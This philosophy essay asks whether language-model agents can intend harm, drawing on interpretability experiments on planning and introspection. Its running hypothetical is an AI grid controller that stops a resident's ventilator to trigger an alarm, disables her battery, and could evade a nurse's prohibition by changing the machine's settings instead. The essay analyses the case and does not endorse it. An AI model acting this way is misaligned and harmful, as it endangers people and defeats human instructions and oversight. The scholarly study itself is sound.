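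Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that our everyday descriptions of chatbots already give us enough evidence to attribute beliefs and intentions to them. We say that a chatbot answered a question, and we are usually right about such things. Answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in attributing those too. By the same reasoning, the controller had intentions if it refused the nurse's request, but so did the cash machine that refused a card. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the rest of the cash machine's behaviour doesn't support a literal reading, but then the evidence for intention would come mainly from the wider pattern of behaviour, and the single description would add little.

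Frankish adopts Dennett's view, which gives chatbots the benefit of the doubt, but still finds a dilemma. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married. It said Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and added that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day and that his bride was also in Berdychiv. Asked where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, it sent her to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks you could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. In another trial, it said he was married in Paris.

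Attributing a belief to a chatbot is useful here, but people also have a reason for telling each other things, and Frankish finds it implausible that a chatbot has one. Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. A chatbot has no needs and gains nothing by informing or advising anyone.

His solution is that a chatbot has a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. Similarly, a chess computer doesn't play for fun or glory, so the simplest interpretation is that it just wants to play chess. In his view, chatbots have a great many beliefs but are "conatively bankrupt", meaning they want almost nothing.

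This doesn't show that the grid controller can't intend harm. Frankish allows chatbots further desires that serve their basic one, and a chess computer that wants to play chess can want to take your bishop. A controller whose only basic desire was to play the grid game could want the ventilator to fail, if that were the winning move. Frankish credits people with more desires than chatbots because people's speech is connected to the other things they do, and a language-model controller also does other things, such as opening switches. It still has no needs, so it would gain nothing for itself from the resident's death, but the means principle condemns a hired killer even if he gains nothing from a death except his pay.

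### Chalmers's quasi-desires

In his paper on interpretability, Chalmers tries to keep what is useful about these attributions without claiming that AI systems have minds. He proposes a broader class of "generalized" attitudes, which need not be mental. A thermostat may have no desires in the ordinary sense, but it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70. He suggests that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's goals and judgments, and stresses that believing a war has started is very different from having war as a goal. The log would list the ventilator's failure as a goal in the alarm case, but only as a judgment about what will happen in the rerouting case. Like Lewis, Chalmers would use facts about a system's internal workings to build the log, and he notes that strictly behavioural approaches have gradually fallen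 out of favour.

Chalmers later introduced the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-desires something if we can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable method of interpretation, as desiring it. An interpretivist would say that this is what desire is, but Chalmers only defines a term and leaves open whether a quasi-desire is a real desire. An investigator could therefore conclude that the controller quasi-intended the ventilator to fail, without taking a side in the dispute about machine minds.

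Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of conversations with language models and offers no account that includes phenomenology, meaning what, if anything, the system experiences. The definition of a quasi-desire does leave out experience, and even very simple machines can satisfy it, since we can interpret their behaviour as wanting something. That is harmless if the word is only a tool for prediction, but it means that having a quasi-intention can't by itself make a system a candidate for blame.

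### Thermostats and shifting personas

Such an easily satisfied definition causes more trouble for interpretivism itself, which claims to describe real beliefs and desires. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models*, argues that interpretivism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Dennett accepts that we can treat a thermostat as having simple beliefs and desires, but his principle of parsimony strictly limits which ones we can attribute to it. A thermostat can't distinguish rooms or boilers from anything else, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot, only that something is too something. A chess program has much richer beliefs and desires, but they are all about the game. Dennett thinks any line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that we merely find convenient to treat that way would be arbitrary.

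If intentions come in degrees, it may be unclear whether some controllers can breach the means principle. That alone isn't a reason to reject interpretivism, because moral rules depend on maturity and consent, which also come in degrees. The heat-seeking missile is a harder case for interpretivism, because an interpretivist should probably grant that it has a thin desire to hit something hot, but nobody would blame it. The principle must therefore require either a richer intention than the missile's or something besides intention.

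The other objection is that a language model's apparent beliefs and desires change with the prompt and with the persona it adopts, which some philosophers regard as a role the model plays. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent, so one may want to beat you at chess while another has no interest in the game. Chalmers likewise argues that we are talking to something tied to a particular conversation's memory, not to the model itself. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the model may instead have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its contradictory statements may be lies.

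Suppose the same model disables the battery when its instructions describe it as an efficient engineer, but leaves it alone when they describe it as a cautious nurse. If each conversation has its own agent, the engineer meant the ventilator to fail and the nurse didn't. If the model always wants to please the operator, it stopped the ventilator as a means of doing so in the first conversation. But if the controller reverses its decision within one conversation because someone altered the layout of its log, no interpretation predicts its conduct well, and an interpretivist should conclude that it had no settled intention about the ventilator. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to them, but that doesn't establish that a given controller has a stable aim in a situation like this one.

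### Whether an interpreted intention matters morally

Nagel thought it wrong to be guided by harm, because harm should repel us. An interpreter finds such guidance in the conduct of a controller that disables batteries and refuses the nurse's request. But Nagel also assumed an agent for whom the victim's suffering is a reason to stop. A missile has no grasp of reasons, so it isn't ignoring this one.

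An interpretivist can ask whether attributing this grasp would help to explain the system's conduct. The score-maximizing controller would rather save six people than five, so the best interpretation includes a desire that the resident live. But it would show no special reluctance to cause her death. If a storm were about to cut the power, with the same result, it would be indifferent between letting that happen and opening the switch. It has only the detached view that Nagel described. A language-model controller might behave differently. It might try every other option first, warn the family, or wait for the operator's approval even though waiting put the patients at greater risk. We might then need to say that it saw something wrong with using the resident in this way. If it disabled the battery anyway, Nagel's description of intending harm would fit it much better.

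Davidson's view ties intention to value more closely than Dennett's does. He thought that an interpreter must find a stranger mostly right about the facts and mostly attached to what the interpreter considers good. Anyone who has intentions by this standard shares enough of our values for Nagel's criticism to make sense. Dennett's standard is easier for a machine to meet, but meeting it doesn't show that the machine recognizes any reason against causing harm.

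## The case that AI systems only imitate or inherit intentions

People who deny that AI systems have intentions think interpretivism sets too low a standard for language models. A language model learned from the writing of people who had intentions, so we should expect its output to look purposeful whether or not it has any purposes. One argument is that the model only reproduces how purposeful people write. Another is that its internal states are the wrong kind of thing to be intentions. A third is that any purpose it serves may belong to its developers or users. Only the third applies to the score-maximizing grid controller, which never learned from anyone's writing.

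### Predicting what a purposeful person would write

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns about words like "believes" because a language model only predicts text. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it produces "Neil Armstrong", and after "Twinkle twinkle", it produces "little star". We see a historical fact in one answer and a nursery rhyme in the other, but the model does the same thing both times. So the model may know that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

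A person who answers the question about Rwanda knows that somebody asked it, has some idea of what the asker already knows, and replies to inform them. According to Shanahan, a simple chatbot can give the same answer without intending to inform anyone.

The argument applies to the grid controller's log. People in human writing often state a plan and then carry it out, so after a statement that the ventilator's failure will set off the alarm, a command that cuts the power is a likely continuation. On this argument, the log resembles a plan because the people who write such things have plans.

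Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, objects to readers who took him for a reductionist. He did not claim that a system built around a language model could never have intentions. When he asks whether something "really" has a belief, he is asking whether we would still use the word once we knew more about how the thing works. He describes a hierarchy of increasingly sophisticated systems, and thinks it becomes more appropriate to speak of belief without caveats as we go up. A controller that reads meters, opens switches and checks the results is well above a simple chatbot in this hierarchy.

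The argument from imitation also assumes that a model can imitate a planner without having anything like a plan. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives reasons to doubt this. Each document in the training data had an author with particular beliefs and goals, so a model can better predict the rest of a document if it infers them.

Andreas tested the idea by training a small network on 10,000 short documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. Some authors believed one set of statements, some another, and some both, including the contradictions between them. The documents did not identify their authors, but Andreas could tell the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through a document. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of what it wrote matched that type.

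He also describes experiments by other researchers on less artificial text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit's value controlled the tone of what the network wrote. In larger models, researchers edited the internal representation of a beaker to represent the beaker as empty, and the models then never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

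If a controller's network works in the same way, then to predict what an engineer determined to save five patients would write, it has to represent in some way that the ventilator must stop. If that representation produces the command to cut the power, and would also produce a command to disable the battery, then the harm is guiding the controller's conduct, even if the network learned all this by imitation. But Andreas's claim is limited. He calls the representations approximate and partial, and the experiments he describes involve product reviews and beakers, not plans to hurt anyone.

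The comparison with an actor doesn't support the argument either. An actor who plays a poisoner normally doesn't intend to poison anybody, because the bottle contains coloured water. If he knows that it contains real poison and pours it anyway because the script requires it, he poisons his colleague intentionally, and loyalty to the script is only his motive. The controller's commands also have real effects, since they open real switches. If a defender of the argument replies that the model, unlike the actor, can't distinguish the stage from the world, the argument then depends on what the model represents, not on the fact that it learned by imitation.

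Developers also train models by reward, but Shanahan doesn't think this changes much. Before this training, a model might complete a sentence about a controversial politician with either praise or an insult. After training on people's ratings, it might call him "a well-known politician" instead. Shanahan says the model still predicts likely words, but now gives more weight to the ones raters would approve of, as if developers had added more text to its training data.

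This is a reasonable description of a model that learned from people's ratings of its answers, but it is less convincing when the reward depends on a result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then strengthens whatever the model did to get the result. A controller trained on thousands of simulated emergencies and rewarded for every survivor could learn to disable batteries because this kept more people alive, even if nobody in its training text had ever disabled one. One could still say that the controller models a distribution of words, but that is true of any system that produces text with some probability.

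Shanahan also imagines raters training a model from scratch by rewarding random strings of text, over a geological length of time, until it can do what an ordinary language model does. He concludes that the finished product matters more than how it came about. If so, learning by imitation is weak evidence that a model lacks intentions. Training by reward doesn't prove that a model has them either, because rewards can produce a habit instead, as they did in the model-free controller that keeps cutting the power to a house that has a battery.

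### Whether the inner states are of the right kind

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' output means nothing, because what a speaker's words mean on a given occasion depends on her intentions, and language models can't have the intentions required.

To support the first premise, they imagine Sita saying "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends. If she thinks it is an animal but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, she has still said something false about an animal.

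Their second premise is the one that matters for machine intentions. They define an *implicit* intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, which the speaker need not put into words, even silently. On this definition, Sita intends to say that an animal is stuck if her thought about the animal explains why she says it. They argue that language models can't meet even this undemanding standard.

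One argument for this view is that software breaks text into fragments and assigns each fragment a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, before the model processes it. "Bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket, so the vector can't settle which meaning is intended. This is true of the vector the network starts with, but later layers revise it using the surrounding text. In the beaker experiments, researchers could tell from the model's representations whether a particular beaker was full or empty, although the word "beaker" was the same. Such readings were up to 97% accurate across their tests. Editing the representation also changed what the model wrote, so the representation seems to have the kind of connection to behaviour that an implicit intention requires.

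Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a network can't know its vectors represent words, because networks with the same design can learn from protein sequences or brain scans. The design alone doesn't show what the vectors represent, but training on English changes a network's settings in ways that training on proteins would not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the settings depend only on statistics. If people spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, their text could have exactly the same statistics, and a model trained on it could turn out identical to one trained on English. They conclude that meaning makes no difference to the model.

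The example is harder to construct than it looks, because English* speakers would be writing about their own world, and that world would need much the same structure as ours for their text to have the same statistics. An agent with tools is also connected to the world by more than words. Whatever "open switch 14" means in English*, sending that command to the grid opens the switch, and the agent gets a new meter reading.

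Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only the intentions needed to say something. A cat can intend to catch a bird without saying anything, and the means principle doesn't require an agent to speak. The argument would change how investigators can use the controller's log, though. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that we give text like the log's an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. On this view, a line about the ventilator doesn't state the controller's plan, though reading it that way might help us predict what the controller will do. Evidence that the controller aims at the failure would have to come from its conduct, such as what it does about the battery.

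Keshet argues more directly against treating language models as agents. He thinks moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must be able to regard its acts as its own, and its thoughts must be about things *for the agent itself*, not just for whoever interprets it. He argues that language models have neither feature, so they can't be morally responsible.

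He illustrates the difference with a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that displays the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. A language-model controller doesn't fit neatly into either category. Suppose it expects the alarm to sound, finds that it hasn't, checks the ventilator and discovers the battery. It has treated its own expectation as wrong, which no thermometer does. Keshet would probably call this another product of learned statistics, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against his view.

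Keshet also stresses that the program picks each fragment of text at random from the model's probabilities, and that randomness isn't choice. He is right, but randomness doesn't rule out choice either. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to unplug a ventilator or smash it still intends to stop it. The program can also take the most probable fragment every time, which removes the randomness, and Keshet wouldn't think that this turned the model into an agent. So the argument depends on what makes some fragments more probable than others.

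He says training doesn't use sampling. That is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own attempts and training adjusts it according to how well they did. His best point is about consistency. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, and he thinks it can't reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but they can usually recognize a contradiction when someone points it out and give up one of the claims. We can test whether a particular model can do this.

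Even if Keshet is right, a controller might still aim at harm. A small child who pinches his sister to make her drop a toy is clearly using her pain as a means, though we don't hold him responsible as we would an adult. Keshet's argument is stronger against the idea that the aim is the controller's *own*.

### Purposes that come from developers and users

A thermostat has no intentions, but it can display the correct temperature because its designers built it to do so. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses this example to defend the view that ChatGPT's statements get their meaning from its designers' intentions. It also describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an e-mail account and receive automatic messages from their bank. No employee is thinking of either Samuel when a message is sent, but the standing intentions of the bank and its customers are enough to determine which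 one it is about.

Purposes might work the same way. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy while its objectives and constraints still come from human design and use. They think we can recognize this autonomy without attributing humanlike intentions to the system. On this view, the grid controller chooses its own steps, but its purpose derives from the people who design and use it.

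A related question is whether machines can also borrow meaning. Lederman and Mahowald start with a photocopier, which can copy a biography of Shakespeare without knowing anything about him. The copy's words still refer to Shakespeare because the original's do. They argue that even a new sentence from a language model can inherit its meaning from human writing, because the model takes its words from that writing and preserves what makes their combinations intelligible.

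New names are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for him and describe him under that name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was later executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the model can't have inherited this reference.

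They consider whose intentions could explain it instead. They think it probably isn't the intentions of the people who rated the model's answers, because they expect a model without such training could do the same. The developers might have a general intention that covers new names, as a thermometer's maker can intend every reading to report the temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the name referred to Robespierre only in the chatbot. The user's intention can't be essential either, because a random process might generate the same prompt. If the reader's interpretation were enough, a sentence formed in sand by the wind could mean something too.

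The problem disappears if the model has intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that it does. They also have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer to anyone, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to accept.

The ventilator's failure in the alarm case is like a new name, because neither the developers nor the operator had it in mind. The operator's general intention to keep people alive doesn't clearly cover everything the controller does to carry it out. A thermometer's maker would accept every correct reading as what she wanted, but the operator might be horrified to learn about the ventilator. Similarly, if you ask a friend to get you to the airport on time and he steals a car to do it, the theft was his idea even though he was serving your purpose.

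So if the controller didn't aim at the failure, nobody did. The failure helped save the patients, but nobody used it as a means to save them. This position is consistent, and it is right about a heat-seeking missile that turns toward a hospital's boiler. It is less plausible about a controller that worked out for itself that stopping the ventilator would release the reserve power. It also implies that the means principle never condemns a machine that devises a harmful means on its own, though the principle might still condemn a person who knowingly used the same means. What developers owe the people such a machine might harm is a separate question.

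### Whose intention it would be

Even if we decide that a language-model controller intended the ventilator to fail, we still have to say what "the controller" is. It could be the trained network, the character the network presents, one running copy, or the whole system including its tools. The answer matters because the means principle forbids an agent to do something even when doing it would save more lives. The principle can guide conduct only if something can receive this prohibition and refrain.

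The trained network is a poor candidate for having the intention, because the same network may be controlling a hundred grids and writing wedding speeches at the same time. Andreas denies that even his small network is, as a whole, an agent with communicative intentions, because what it writes in one document contradicts what it writes in the next. He attributes beliefs only to the particular authors that a network is modelling. It is also hard to give a network an order, since retraining it is more like operating on someone's brain than telling him to do something. If the network disabled batteries in every conversation, whichever character it was playing, we could fairly say it had a dangerous tendency, but a tendency isn't yet an intention about this ventilator.

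Perhaps the intention belongs to the character, since a model's conduct can change with its persona. Andreas reports that a prompt about a careful "Professor Smith" raised a model's rate of truthful answers from about 38% to 58% on a set of questions that often attract false answers online, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. But there may not be one definite character. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan compares a language model to an actor in an improvised performance, but says it is better to think of the model as maintaining a distribution over many possible characters. Early in the emergency, the controller's log might fit both a ruthless engineer and a cautious one. If the program then happens to generate a sentence about exploiting the alarm, the ruthless engineer becomes more likely. Before that, it would be wrong to say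 that the controller was already planning to stop the ventilator.

A character also can't cut off anyone's electricity. Macbeth kills Duncan only in the play, and if a real king died on stage, we would ask what the actor had done. It seems better to treat the character as a description of how the software is behaving, much as "ruthless" describes a person.

A running copy is the network together with the text it is currently working from. If a nurse types "leave the ventilator alone", her message reaches this copy and not the copies that control other grids. The plan to stop the ventilator is also in this copy's text, if it is anywhere. Unlike a person, the controller could be duplicated after it had made its plan, and forbidding one copy to act would not stop the other. We would have to tell both, as we would with two human conspirators, and a new copy that starts work tomorrow may need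 to be told again.

Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to say that a bare language model believes something, but that it at least makes sense to say this of the larger system that contains the model. He describes a robot called SayCan that can clean up a spill. A language model estimates how useful each possible action would be, a separate program uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are possible, and the robot combines the two estimates to choose an action. If a grid controller works like this, the combined system decides to cut the power, and neither part decides alone.

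It can be hard to say where one AI system ends and another begins. Suppose one running copy works out the alarm plan and sends another copy only the instruction to cut the power to the house. The second copy cuts the power without knowing why. The system as a whole still acts in order to make the ventilator fail, just as an air force acts in order to kill children when a general chooses a school as a target and tells the pilot only its coordinates. But we would say that the general intended the children's deaths and that the pilot did not. By analogy, the intention belongs to the copy that made the plan, and the other copy is one of its tools.

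The best candidate is therefore a running copy together with the tools it controls, because it has the plan, can carry it out, and can receive an order not to. The score-maximizing controller cannot receive orders, although its engineers can change its scores or remove some of its options.

The nurse's message only changes which words the language-model controller is likely to produce next, but this doesn't show that she isn't telling it anything, since speaking to a person also works by changing something in his brain. A better test is what the controller does with the prohibition. Suppose the nurse forbids it to cut the power to the house, and it finds that it can stop the ventilator by remotely changing the machine's settings instead. If it does so, it has followed her instruction literally but missed its purpose. If it gives up on using the ventilator at all, it has treated what she said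 as a reason not to use the resident.

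## Experiments on inner plans and on models' reports of their reasons

The controller's response to the nurse doesn't show whether it had been following a plan to stop the ventilator until then or working out each command afresh. Researchers have begun to study such questions by finding the states inside a language model that correspond to a task or a goal, changing them, and observing what the model does next. They have also asked models to explain their outputs and checked the explanations against what happened inside the models. Most of these experiments concern single words, so some argument is needed to apply them to a controller that stops a ventilator to set off an alarm.

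### States that set a task

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each fragment of the text, every layer passes on a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer revises. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier fragments to later ones. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied which heads matter when a model picks up a task from examples.

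A model shown the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", and then the word "up", will usually answer "down" without being told to give opposites. Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry information about the task. They averaged each of these heads' outputs over examples of the task and summed the averages to get a single list of numbers, a function vector. When they added the vector for opposites to the model's activations while it read the word "common", with no examples, it answered "rare". Other function vectors made models translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries.

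An investigator could use the same technique on the grid controller. Ward and colleagues had to reword GPT-4's prompts, which made their results harder to interpret. An investigator who had found the state that stands for stopping the ventilator could remove it without changing the prompt. If the controller then stopped looking for ways around the battery, that state was part of the reason it had been looking.

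But the controller might not have a single such state. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from different kinds of prompt, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that the vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they point in almost unrelated directions. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a vector taken from one kind of prompt can set the task in another even if the model ordinarily uses a different vector for each. They also identified what they call concept vectors, which are more stable across formats. So a controller that receives its meter readings as a table one night and as sentences the next might disable the battery both times through different states, and the investigator who removed the state she found on the first night might see no effect on the second.

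### A rhyme chosen before the line

A function vector sets a general task, whereas a plan aims at something further ahead and shapes the steps toward it. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment on rhyming that the philosopher Iwan Williams recounts in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude could have improvised this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or picked the last word first and written toward it.

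To find out, Anthropic's researchers built a simplified copy of the model. Its parts reproduce what the original parts do but with far fewer units active at a time, so a person can often tell what each unit stands for. The researchers call these units features, and an output feature makes a particular word more likely. At the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second, an output feature for "rabbit" was active. It made "rabbit" more likely as the last word of the second line and influenced the words before it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Claude ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", Claude wrote a line about freeing the carrot from "the garden's green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

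So "starving" appears in the original line partly because it leads up to "rabbit". In the alarm case, the controller likewise cuts the power because the cut leads up to the alarm. The couplet is a much shorter plan, and Claude was choosing only words, but the example shows that a language model can select a step because of where it leads.

Later studies found something similar in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning even in the smallest models it covers, though the signs are weaker there. At the end of the first line of verse, a model's activations represent the planned rhyme family, and at the end of a question they represent the planned answer. Changing either representation with a simple adjustment to the activations changes what the model goes on to write.

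*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether features like the one for "rabbit" work outside poetry. The experimenters took features that push a model toward a particular word in a couplet, strengthened them three, five or seven times, and had the model continue fragments of simple stories. Larger models reached the word more often and were more likely to adapt the preceding text so that it fitted. This is a small-scale version of the readiness to adjust that matters under the means principle. But strengthening a feature too much could make a model produce the word where it made no sense, or produce nothing else, and some features seldom produced their word at all. The experimenters describe their uncertainty about these features as "rather high".

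### Williams's five marks

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, summarized on his PhilPeople page, Iwan Williams asks how closely function vectors and output features resemble human intentions. He draws five marks of intention from the philosophical literature, especially Bratman's planning theory, but doesn't treat them as a definition.

| Mark | What a human intention is like | What Williams finds in the models |
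|---|---|---|
| Directive function | It works to make the world match it, whereas a belief works to match the world | Some evidence for both kinds of state, with doubts about what counts as a function |
| Distance in time | It can concern the next second or next summer | Some range, reaching at least ten fragments ahead |
| Abstraction | It can leave the details open | Fairly strong evidence |
| Commitment | It settles on one option and resists reconsideration | The weakest match |
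| Planning | It prompts a search for means and rules out conflicting intentions | Fairly strong evidence for output features |

The doubts about directive function arise because "function" has two senses. In the first sense, a thing's function is what it does within a larger system. Function vectors and output features clearly have directive functions in this sense, because they make the model do things. In the second sense, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists, as hearts exist because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. A model that has only learned to predict existing text never produced its own text during training. Its "rabbit" feature may exist because it helped the model predict how other people's couplets would end, and the feature's ability to steer the model's own couplets may be a side effect. A model that developers have also trained on its own attempts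 is different, because training can preserve a state for what it makes the model do. Williams therefore thinks that some models may have directive states in the second sense and others only in the first.

Williams raises a further complication about timing. A model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a feature that becomes active during reading has no output to direct yet and may work more like a description of the text. The same state could then be closer to a belief while the controller reads its instructions and closer to an intention once it starts sending commands.

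The problem for commitment is that "rabbit" wasn't the only candidate. Features for "grab it" and "habit" were also active, and all of them seemed to influence the line. Because of the random draw, the line might end in "rabbit" seven times out of ten and "habit" the other three. Someone who intends to spend a holiday in Denmark doesn't at the same time intend to spend it in Thailand, though she may want to go to both. Williams concludes that these states bias the model toward an outcome without settling on it. He allows that another state in the model may settle it, but he suspects that the problem lies deeper, in the way these networks work.

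This is less damaging than it might seem. If the program always took the most probable fragment, the same model with the same features would write "rabbit" every time and appear fully committed. The apparent lack of commitment therefore comes partly from a setting outside the network. The couplet, at a dozen words, is also too short to show much about whether the model resists reconsidering its plan. And the means principle doesn't require lasting commitment. If a controller wavered between stopping the ventilator and asking the operator for help, and then stopped the ventilator to set off the alarm, its earlier inclination to ask for help would not change why it acted.

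In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams and five co-authors reach a more favourable conclusion about the intentions that art requires. They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought an artist must have, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models. Intending harm may well require something different, because a person can use someone as a means without meaning anything by it, whereas an artist needs to mean something by the work.

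### Plans in agents that move around

The experiments on function vectors and rhymes don't involve an agent that acts and then finds out what happened. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented in 2026, comes closer. A language-model agent had to cross a two-dimensional grid to reach a goal. The experimenters varied the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals, and compared the agent's moves with the best possible route, much as Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare a car's conduct with the best plan for causing an accident. The agent did worse as the task got harder, but its performance held up when the experimenters changed the grid in ways that left it equally difficult.

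They also looked for the agent's internal map of the grid. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each cell held the agent, the goal, a wall, a pad or nothing. It was right for about 70% of cells. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations was right for about 39%, which suggests that the model doesn't store the map in any straightforward form. The model represented its own position and the goal's coarsely but consistently.

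Finding the goal marked on an agent's internal map doesn't show that the agent is aiming at it, though. The grid controller in the rerouting case might represent the ventilator accurately just because it predicts that the ventilator will fail. The test is whether the agent would head somewhere else if an experimenter moved the goal on its internal map and left the real grid alone. A probe that only reads activations can't test this.

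Experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban come closer to an answer. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned to play from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game. Using probes, they could read from its activations where it would move and which way it would push the boxes, well before it did so. When they altered these representations, the agent's behaviour changed to match. It seemed to plan forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares at the same time, and it played better if it had extra time to compute before moving.

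"Model-free" describes how engineers build and train a system, and the Sokoban agent shows that such a system can still develop plans during training. If the model-free grid controller had learned on thousands of houses with different obstacles, it might represent the ventilator's failure as a step toward the alarm and look for a way round the battery. A controller trained without obstacles would have had no use for such a plan. So the name of the training method alone doesn't tell us whether a controller can aim at harm.

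### Whether looking inside is enough

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the way researchers usually look for mental states in these experiments, which is to find a state in the network and classify it by comparing it with a list of the features that beliefs or intentions have. They think this approach tends to leave several classifications open. Goldstein and Levinstein think it has an advantage with language models because, although we have less evidence from their behaviour than from people's, we have "perfect internal access" to them.

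Friedman and Duede's main example concerns belief. Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide what she says and must fit with the other things she takes to be true. We tell them apart by watching her in other settings. She may drop the acceptance over dinner, because it depends on what is at stake, whereas a belief stays with her across settings and responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe that picks out what a model treats as true will pick out both states without distinguishing them.

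Investigators may also mislabel the states they find. A language model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello has some representation of the board, but Friedman and Duede point out that researchers who look for black and white squares in it get very different results from researchers who look for "my" and "your" squares. Suppose an investigator labels a state in the controller "the resident dies", but in every scene she tested where the resident died, the ventilator also stopped and the alarm sounded. The state may represent one of those events instead. The closeness problem therefore affects the investigator's choice of labels as well as the agent's description of its plan.

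Friedman and Duede also dispute Williams's verdict on commitment. Following the philosopher Sarah Paul, they argue that when people make plans, they constantly keep a Plan B in mind. We often choose a way of carrying out Plan A that would let us switch if we had to, so the fallback influences what we do even though we haven't adopted it. Perhaps "habit" influences the line about the rabbit in the same way.

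The comparison is only partly convincing. A traveller who has settled on a cab and keeps the bus in reserve takes the bus only if the cab doesn't come. If "habit" were a fallback in this sense, it should appear mainly when something has blocked "rabbit", but it can also appear by chance in sampling. Still, Friedman and Duede are right that a single couplet can't show which description is better. An experimenter would have to see what the model does when a blocked rhyme becomes available again, or when the instructions give it more reason to prefer one ending.

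They propose starting with behaviour instead, and varying a model's training, standing instructions, prompts, tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it keeps. They borrow an analogy from neuroscience, where some researchers have argued that nobody would discover flight by studying a single feather. You have to see that birds fly before you can ask what feathers contribute.

This is good advice about the controller, because it amounts to running the battery test in many settings. But behaviour can be ambiguous. When GPT-4 translated the instructions for an explosive and then refused, its behaviour didn't show whether it had changed its mind or had only just understood the text. An experimenter who could see whether a representation of the explosive was active during the first translation would have learned something that further conversation probably wouldn't show. Friedman and Duede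 deny only that such work can settle the matter alone.

### Noticing an inserted thought

It would be easier if the investigator could just ask the controller why it cut the power. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2025, sets out four conditions for treating a model's answer about itself as real introspection. The answer has to be accurate, and it has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different answer. That dependence has to run inside the network and not through text the model has already written, because anyone can read that text. Finally, the model has to register that it is in the state, rather than just say whatever the state makes it likely to say.

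To test this, the experimenters needed to know something about what was in a model's network, so they inserted a concept themselves. They recorded Claude's activations on a passage in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a comparison passage, which gave them a vector that roughly represented "all caps". Then they told the model that they might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the topic.

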